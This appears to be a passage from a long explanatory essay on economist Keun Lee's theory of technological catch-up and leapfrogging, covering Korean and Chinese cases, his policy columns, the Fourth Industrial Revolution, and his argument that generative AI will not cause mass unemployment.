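Lee described two barriers besides capability failure (firms' lack of research experience). One is size failure, in which a country has too few large companies able to compete worldwide. The other is intellectual property protection in rich countries, which stops latecomers from selling close imitations there.

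Lee had good evidence for the patent barrier. The US International Trade Commission once banned imports of Samsung chips for infringing Texas Instruments' patents. In a 2004 survey of small Korean makers of semiconductor equipment, 64.3% named patent disputes as the biggest obstacle to producing parts and materials locally. He also cited his 2016 study with Wonkyu Shin and Walter Park, which found that better technology did less to raise a country's exports when the importing country protected intellectual property more strongly. The effect was clearest for exporters whose technology was catching up.

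A detour is an indirect route around such barriers. Lee recommended three:

- **Minor inventions first:** a country encourages small improvements through trademarks and petty patents, which protect lesser inventions, before it strengthens ordinary patents.
- **Foreign supply chains, then local ones:** its firms learn by making parts or goods for foreign companies, later rely more on domestic suppliers, and then return to world markets with more valuable products.
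- **Short-cycle technology first:** it takes the route that Lee had recommended in 2013.

In Lee's sequence, a country enters late, takes detours to build its ability while the leaders are still ahead, and then uses that ability to leapfrog them. Korea took a detour when it specialised in information technology before attempting slower-changing fields such as pharmaceuticals. It leapfrogged when its companies were first to sell digital televisions that met the new American standard. Lee compared leapfrogging to flying in a balloon after someone has kicked away the ladder, which requires good weather and a trained pilot.

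The sequence gives governments little help with timing. A country that moves away from foreign supply chains too early loses access to the firms it was learning from, but if it waits too long it remains a supplier of cheap parts. Lee noted that Taiwanese firms moved step by step from assembly to design and then to their own brands, in collaboration with multinationals. Korea's large business groups went directly from assembling for others to selling under their own brands, and were more independent of foreign firms. Since two of his most successful cases took different routes, other countries have reason to be cautious about copying either.

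### China and the retreat of globalisation

Lee's next book, *China's Technological Leapfrogging and Economic Catch-up*, which Oxford University Press published around the end of 2021, applied the approach to a much larger economy. One of his best Chinese cases comes from a 2016 study, written with two co-authors, of the telecommunications company Huawei and its Swedish rival Ericsson. Huawei's early patents relied on Ericsson's. Later ones cited Ericsson's less and cited Huawei's own patents, recent inventions and scientific papers more. This is good evidence that Huawei caught up by taking a different technological path, although patent citations can't show how much of its commercial success came from doing so.

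*Innovation–Development Detours for Latecomers* (2024) focused on relations between local and foreign firms. Lee argued that a country should invite foreign companies in to learn from them, but that it needs strong companies of its own by the time it reaches middle income, because foreign firms then become less willing to share technology and may move to places with lower wages. He considered domestic ownership more important than manufacturing itself, so a country might also advance through services or natural resources.

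Lee thought the retreat of globalisation made this strategy easier. The financial crisis, American tariffs on China, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had weakened the case for relying on distant suppliers, and governments had more freedom to support their own industries. But Korea's leapfrogs depended on foreign knowledge and customers. A latecomer today may find it easier to protect its firms but harder to find a partner like Qualcomm or to export its products.

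Lee also claimed in his 2024 book that no country has become rich without some globally recognised big businesses. This is hard to reconcile with Mauritius, one of the few countries to have escaped the middle-income trap by 2008. Large companies may also be partly a result of growth, since rich countries have more capital and skilled workers to build them.

### Policy advice

Lee has argued for an active state in columns for Project Syndicate, an international opinion site. *How South Korea Broke the Development Mold* (June 2024) attributed the country's success to its government's willingness to depart from economic orthodoxy. *What Fiscally Sound Industrial Policy Can Do* (May 2024) presented three affordable tools for supporting domestic growth. CDMA is an example of such a policy, because the government created a market by declaring a national standard and did not have to buy the phones.

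In *India Needs More Big Businesses* (August 2024), Lee considered how India could become an economic superpower on a par with China. He reasoned in the 2024 book that entering advanced manufacturing takes more money and skill than small firms can usually gather. India's information-technology services offer another model. Lee and two co-authors found in 2014 that Indian firms succeeded in that sector after a new technology appeared and the government changed its rules on foreign companies.

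*The Chip War Turns Two* (October 2024) assessed American efforts to become self-sufficient in microchips and prevent China from doing the same. The history of memory chips suggests that such measures can have unintended effects. In 1986 the United States and Japan agreed on a minimum price for memory chips in the American market, to limit a price war between their producers. According to Lee and Malerba, the agreement gave Japanese firms a windfall and helped Korean firms strengthen their position. Restrictions on China could likewise help Chinese chipmakers by leaving them more of the home market, though they also make it harder for these firms to obtain advanced equipment.

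Lee has also warned about the risks of leapfrogging, calling it "a double-edged sword" in an interview for Pesquisa FAPESP's *Windows of opportunity* (2018). His example was Solyndra, an American maker of non-silicon solar panels that went bankrupt in 2011. The market was not ready for its more expensive technology. He concluded that the state should share the risk when a company makes such a bet. However, Solyndra had a large US government loan guarantee, so its failure also shows that sharing the risk can leave taxpayers with the loss.

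### Can the theory identify a window in advance?

Lee and Malerba wrote that windows of opportunity tend to open often and unexpectedly. In *An evolutionary perspective on economic catch-up by latecomers*, Malerba and Lee (2021) added that catch-up is not deterministic and that nobody can plan it in detail. The theory therefore predicts that leaders will keep losing their positions, but it usually can't predict which leader will fall next, or when.

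Some windows are easier to foresee than others. The memory chip industry had a new generation of chips every three or four years and recurring recessions, so Japanese and later Korean firms could prepare by investing while their rivals were cautious. Governments can also open windows themselves through policy. Major changes in technology are the hardest to judge, because their effect depends on whether they make the leaders' skills obsolete. The move from analogue to digital hurt Motorola and Japan's television makers but strengthened the camera makers Canon and Nikon, which already had much of the necessary expertise.

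Fabio Landini, Lee and Malerba (2017) built a computer model in which leadership is likely to change when a new technology is disruptive, the leaders are slow to adopt it and latecomers learn quickly. With different settings, the model can also produce failed catch-up, lasting leadership, shared leadership or the return of an old leader. The theory is therefore consistent with many histories, and using it to forecast would require measuring those conditions before the outcome was known.

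The right policy may also depend on the industry, so what worked for Korean phones may not work for, say, solar panels. Binz (2020) compared four industries and found that the speed of early changes in leadership and the policies that helped latecomers differed among them.

The Korean cases also don't show who is best at choosing technologies. The government was right to persist with CDMA when companies had doubts, but Samsung was right to ignore the government's advice on memory chips. Korea's approach to digital television is the easiest to recommend, because it did not require anyone to know the winning standard in advance.

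Lee and Malerba made one testable forecast, that leadership in cameras was likely to change as mirrorless models spread. They named Sony, Panasonic and Samsung among the challengers. Sony became one of the largest camera makers, but Canon stayed ahead of it and Samsung left the business.

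## The Fourth Industrial Revolution, AI and jobs

The Fourth Industrial Revolution is a label for the recent wave of digital technologies, including AI, robotics and the internet of things (machines and everyday objects that exchange data). The term became popular after Klaus Schwab used it at the World Economic Forum in 2016. Lee studied whether these technologies break with earlier ones, since a break could open a window of opportunity for latecomers. In 2023 he argued that AI was unlikely to cause mass unemployment.

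### How new are the technologies?

Lee worked on this subject with Jongho Lee, also of Seoul National University. They compared South Korea with four European countries in *The National Innovation System (NIS) and Readiness for the 4th Industrial Revolution* (2018). In *Is the fourth industrial revolution a continuation of the third industrial revolution* (2021), they used US patents to compare the technologies of the Fourth Industrial Revolution with those of the Third, the earlier wave of computers and electronics.

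They looked at the patents' technology cycle time, their originality and how heavily they drew on science. They also looked at generality, which measures how widely an invention influences later ones. Economists usually calculate it from the shares s₁ to sₙ of later citations that come from each of n fields:

generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Generality is 0 if all the later citations come from one field and 0.75 if they come equally from four fields. A general-purpose technology such as electricity, which changes many industries, should score highly.

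Patents of all kinds had become more original and more reliant on science, and their cycle times had lengthened. The newer patents scored higher on all three measures in a simple comparison, but the differences became insignificant or reversed once Lee and Lee allowed for these trends.

The newer technologies, including AI, also had lower generality than those of the Third Industrial Revolution. Lee and Lee concluded that they might not count as a new general-purpose technology. Inventors of the newer technologies kept citing patents from the computer age or earlier, so the Fourth Industrial Revolution looked like a continuation of the Third, which had broken more sharply with the past. The five technologies Lee and Lee chose to represent the Fourth still had higher originality and generality and shorter cycle times than the average technology of the 2010s.

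Generality is hard to judge for recent patents because later inventors have had little time to cite them. Patents also record inventions, not how people use them, and a company can reorganise its work around a chatbot without patenting anything.

The results are mostly discouraging for latecomers. In Lee's theory, a longer cycle time means more old knowledge to master, so a country that missed the computer age can't easily start with AI. However, AI and the other new technologies may be easier to enter than most alternatives, since their cycle times are shorter than average for their period.

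### Can latecomers use them to leapfrog?

Lee had been more hopeful in *Economics of Technological Leapfrogging*, his 2019 paper for the UN Industrial Development Organization. He thought the Fourth Industrial Revolution could be a new technological paradigm, and so a window of opportunity. In his view, whether a country could use it depended "entirely" on its response and readiness, which he broke down into industrial policy, digital literacy, workers' skills relative to their wages, the size of the home market and the country's place in global supply chains.

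He described three ways the new technologies threatened latecomers. Cheaper automation makes low wages less attractive to manufacturers. Companies may move production back to rich countries, and he gave Apple and Adidas as examples. Supply chains may also become more regional as firms try to deliver faster and suit local tastes, which would reduce the advantage of making goods for the whole world in one place. Adidas turned out to be a weak example, because in November 2019 it announced that it would close its automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States and use some of their technology at suppliers in Asia.

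Most of the new technologies came from advanced economies. Lee wrote that these technologies looked like a "counter-attack" against East Asian latecomers, and that the leaders already had a head start. That head start is a serious problem for leapfrogging, which relies on everyone being a beginner when a new technology appears. Lee still thought latecomers had some time to respond, and he divided them into three groups.

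| Type of economy | Opportunity | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own manufacturing base | Move from mass production straight to smart factories | Firms' existing skills |
| Relies on foreign-owned factories | Keep and upgrade those factories | Training good enough to persuade multinationals to stay |
| Stronger in services | Use the technologies in services, or in manufacturing that includes services | Success in services, which may later help local manufacturing |

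Lee thought countries with their own manufacturing base were the most promising. Their factories typically used mass production, sometimes called Industry 2.0. He thought they could skip ordinary automation (Industry 3.0) and go directly to smart factories (Industry 4.0), where connected machines share data and adjust production. This may be harder than skipping a generation of memory chips, because a smart factory usually contains automated machines, and a firm that has never run any has to learn to run and connect them at the same time.

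Lee allowed for this by giving different advice to different firms. Start-ups were the most likely to create new paths, since they had little money invested in old methods. Established firms with some technological experience could skip a stage. Firms that lagged behind should build up their skills in a niche before trying to leapfrog.

The two risks that Korea faced with CDMA, choosing the wrong technology and finding no early customers, also apply here. Lee's example was 5G mobile networks. Korean companies were preparing phones designed for 5G, while Verizon and Motorola planned to add 5G modules to 4G phones, and Huawei reportedly planned to use a different version of the standard. A company making drones or self-driving systems would have had to guess which of these its customers would use.

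Lee illustrated the opportunities with individual companies. Deep Glint, founded in Beijing in 2013 by a former Google researcher, used AI to analyse camera images and received support from Chinese government programmes before it attracted private investors. In Kenya, M-Kopa combined solar panels, low-energy lights and mobile payments so rural households could switch from kerosene lamps to solar power without waiting for the electricity grid.

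Another example was eFishery, an Indonesian start-up whose sensors detect when fish are hungry and release food. Lee reported that its feeders cut feed use by about 21%, and he expected the company to have a large effect on Indonesian fish farming. In 2025 an investigation found that eFishery's managers had greatly inflated its sales, so its reported growth is poor evidence for leapfrogging.

M-Kopa's customers skipped a stage as users of technology that mostly came from elsewhere. This is a weaker kind of leapfrogging than Korea's in digital television, where latecomers became leading producers. Lee's cases support the claim that poorer countries can benefit early from new digital technologies, but give less reason to expect these countries to overtake the leaders.

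### The argument that AI will not cause mass unemployment

In *The Myth of AI-Driven Unemployment*, published by Project Syndicate in June 2023, Lee responded to the fear that generative AI would replace professionals as well as factory workers. He mentioned an estimate that up to 47% of American jobs could be automated. That figure, from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, is an estimate of the share of jobs technically at high risk of automation, not a forecast of unemployment.

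Lee's argument has three premises:

1. Product innovation, meaning new or better goods, adds jobs in the long run.
2. Process innovation, meaning new ways of making existing goods, has roughly no net effect on jobs.
3. Generative AI will bring a considerable amount of product innovation, as well as process innovation.

Lee concluded that if all three are true, generative AI could have a positive overall effect on employment. The word "could" makes his conclusion more cautious than the title.

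The argument depends on the balance between two effects. The displacement effect is the loss of jobs when firms can produce the same output with fewer workers. The compensation effect is the gain in jobs when new or cheaper goods increase demand.

A new product usually has a strong compensation effect, but it may also take customers from rival firms, which then cut jobs. Economists call this the business-stealing effect. Suppose three phone makers employ 100 people each, and one launches a much better phone. It hires 30 people while its rivals lay off a total of 20, so the industry gains only 10 jobs. If the rivals then copy the phone and win back some customers, they hire again, and the industry may end up with 330 or 340 workers. Lee expected business stealing to fade in this way as new products spread.

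The displacement effect of a new process does not fade, because a firm that has learned to make the same goods with fewer people has no reason to go back. But lower costs may lead to lower prices, higher sales and more hiring. Lee thought it almost impossible to predict which effect would be larger, and considered a roughly neutral overall effect on jobs the most likely.

He also wrote that AI might be a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity or microelectronics, which is hard to reconcile with his 2021 finding. Lee did not explain the difference. Generative AI may account for it, since it is useful in many more kinds of work than the AI inventions in earlier patents.

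### The evidence from Korean companies

Lee's first two premises come from a study with Jisun Lim, his former doctoral student and an economist at the Korea Military Academy. *Does Innovation by Firms Still Create Jobs even after the Business Stealing* (Lim and Lee, 2023) uses long-term data on Korean firms and sectors. The sector data let Lim and Lee count the jobs that innovators' rivals lost, which a study of individual firms can miss.

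Lim and Lee found that when the share of a sector's workers employed by product-innovating firms rose by one percentage point, the sector's net job growth rose by about 0.1 points in the long run. The short-run effect was about 0.05 points, according to Lim's Korean-language article on ChatGPT and unemployment, *챗GPT(생성형 AI)와 실업* (2023). If the share of workers in such firms rose from 30% to 40%, job growth of 2% would become about 2.5% in the short run and 3% in the long run. Lim and Lee attributed the larger long-run effect to business stealing fading over time. Process innovation had no significant effect.

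The sector study probably used data from 1999 to 2009, as Lim and Lee (2019) did in a related paper, *Employment effect of innovation under different market structures*. They studied 11,369 Korean manufacturers and also found, at the firm level, that product innovation increased employment and process innovation made no significant difference.

This is good evidence that new products had created jobs in Korea, although some of the link may exist because growing industries attract firms with new products. The article can't measure the effect of generative AI. Seoul National University's record dates it to May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, and its data are probably much older.

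Korean manufacturers were also unusually well placed to turn innovation into jobs. In her doctoral thesis, *Dynamic analysis of the employment effect of innovation in different market structure* (2016), Lim used a national survey of manufacturers to explain why innovation had not reduced employment. She attributed this mostly to exports, because new processes and large-scale production made Korean goods cheaper and foreign customers bought more of them. She also found that process innovation created fewer jobs in markets with less competition.

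Lim warned that displacement would grow if Korean firms lost export markets to China and had to rely on domestic customers. The same innovation may therefore displace more workers in countries that export less, or in services sold mostly at home.

Other research supports the claim about product innovation better than the one about process innovation. Kwon, Park and colleagues found in *Innovation activities and the creation of new employment* that product innovation helped to create jobs at 532 Korean manufacturers, while process innovation had a negative effect. Fukao, Ikeuchi and colleagues (2017) found in *Innovation and employment growth in Japan* that product innovation increased employment in manufacturing and process innovation increased it elsewhere in the economy. They measured product innovation by research spending and process innovation by investment in equipment and other capital,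 so their results are not directly comparable with Lee's.

The Japanese result is encouraging for Lee, because generative AI affects many service jobs. But Japanese firms outside manufacturing may have hired more people because they were opening new shops and warehouses, which is different from giving office workers software that can do some of their work.

### Will AI lead mainly to new products?

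Lee supported his third premise with a forecast by the accounting and consulting firm PwC. PwC expected AI to add almost $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030, or 14% of global output, with 45% of the gains coming from better products. It also expected AI to make products more varied, personal and affordable.

This is the weakest part of the argument. PwC published the forecast in 2017, so it could not account for ChatGPT or similar systems. PwC also estimated economic output, not employment. Even if the forecast is right, 55% of the gains would come from sources other than better products. Many of these gains would come from workers producing more, which is where displacement is most likely.

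The distinction between products and processes is also less clear for AI than for phones. An automated customer-service system is a new product for the company that sells it and a new process for the call centre that buys it. The seller may hire 50 people while its customers cut 500 jobs. A study that compares innovation and employment within each sector could count the 50 hires as a gain from product innovation without connecting them to the 500 job cuts.

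Lim came closer to this problem in her article. She suggested that generative AI would mostly change processes at large platforms such as Google and the Korean company Naver, but would help video makers, cartoonists and app developers create new products. The effect on jobs would depend on which use became more important. She wanted the government to direct its investment towards new products, which is sensible advice if the outcome is still open.

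An even more important assumption is that new products will need human workers. In the past, machines that took over some tasks couldn't do most of the new ones, so firms had to hire people as demand grew. If AI can do much of the work that new products create, sales may rise without much hiring. Korean data from the 2000s can't settle this, because no technology then could do such a wide range of office work.

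### What has happened since 2023

Lee pointed out that Americans had heard gloomy forecasts about jobs a decade earlier, yet unemployment was at a record low. Lim gave the rate as 3.4% in April 2023. The rate was above 4% for most of 2024 and 2025, still low by historical standards. But particular groups, such as people looking for their first job, can have difficulties even when the national rate is low.

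Young people in Korea seem to be in this position. In *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책*, a paper on President Lee Jae-myung's AI policy, Jang Ji-yeon of the Korea Labor Institute wrote that companies were hiring fewer new workers because they expected AI to improve. She described a serious youth employment crisis and distinguished it from the benefits AI might bring later. Because these companies were acting on expectations, their decisions show little about how many jobs AI will replace or create in the long run. Jang recommended vocational training and support for young people who take risks. Keun Lee had also called for government retraining programmes because he expected that workers' skills would not match the new jobs.

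None of this refutes Lee, because his claim was about the long run and he expected some jobs to disappear first. Low American unemployment doesn't confirm his argument either, since it has many causes besides AI. A better test would follow industries in which most firms have adopted new AI products. If business stealing faded there and total employment still fell, that would count strongly against his account. Such a test needs about a decade of data, and ChatGPT was released only four years ago.

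### Smart factories, regulation and wages

Lee's main example of successful automation was Korean manufacturing. He wrote that the government had once hesitated to encourage automation because it might replace workers, but now strongly supported smart factories. Firms that adopted them cut costs, became competitive with Chinese rivals again and hired more people as sales recovered. Lim added that automation could bring back Korean companies that had moved abroad because of high wages at home.

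Neither gave figures for the jobs created. The example is plausible and fits Lim's thesis, since the gains came from winning customers in competition with foreign firms. But not every country can gain this way. If Chinese factories adopt the same technology, Korean firms may lose their advantage and still need fewer workers. The example is therefore better evidence for Lee's warning that countries which reject AI may lose jobs to those that adopt it than for the idea that AI increases employment worldwide.

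In *Keun Lee Says More*, published in August 2023, Project Syndicate asked him what governments should do to support employment and how they should balance support for AI companies with discipline. He said it was most important to avoid "excessive regulations" on AI-related innovation. He expected countries that left room for experiments to get more new ideas and collect data on where they most needed regulation.

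This argument supports regulating AI later, with better information, rather than leaving it unregulated. It works well when mistakes are small and easy to reverse, such as a poor trial of software in one office, but less well if the harm is hard to undo by the time the data arrive. Lee was answering a question about jobs, so his reply is not evidence of his views on AI safety.

Lee also forecast that wages would rise and working hours would fall as AI made workers more productive. He expected some white-collar professionals to lose part of their pay advantage over other workers, which would reduce some kinds of income inequality. He added that the details would depend on how people applied AI, and that governments would need to reform labour markets accordingly.

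Shorter hours would continue a long trend, and Korea has plenty of room to cut. Its workers averaged 1,901 hours in 2022, compared with 1,341 in Germany, according to the OECD figures that Lim used. Higher wages are less certain, since employers may keep much of the gain if workers are easy to replace. The white-collar pay advantage could also shrink because companies need fewer professionals, which would make pay more equal but leave people who expected good jobs unable to find them.

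Lee's known statements on AI and employment date from 2023. His author page on a New Zealand news site lists fifteen commentaries from February 2022 to March 2026, and only the one from June 2023 has AI in its title. His Center's economic outlook for 2026 also covers AI, but it has too many contributors to indicate his own opinion.

Korean policy has meanwhile moved partly in the direction he advised. South Korea's AI action plan of February 2026 aims to make the country one of the world's three leading AI powers, and regulatory reform is one of its twelve areas. Jang put AI spending in the government's 2026 budget proposal at 10.1 trillion won. Lee had left his advisory post years earlier, and nothing in the plan's published summary connects it with him.
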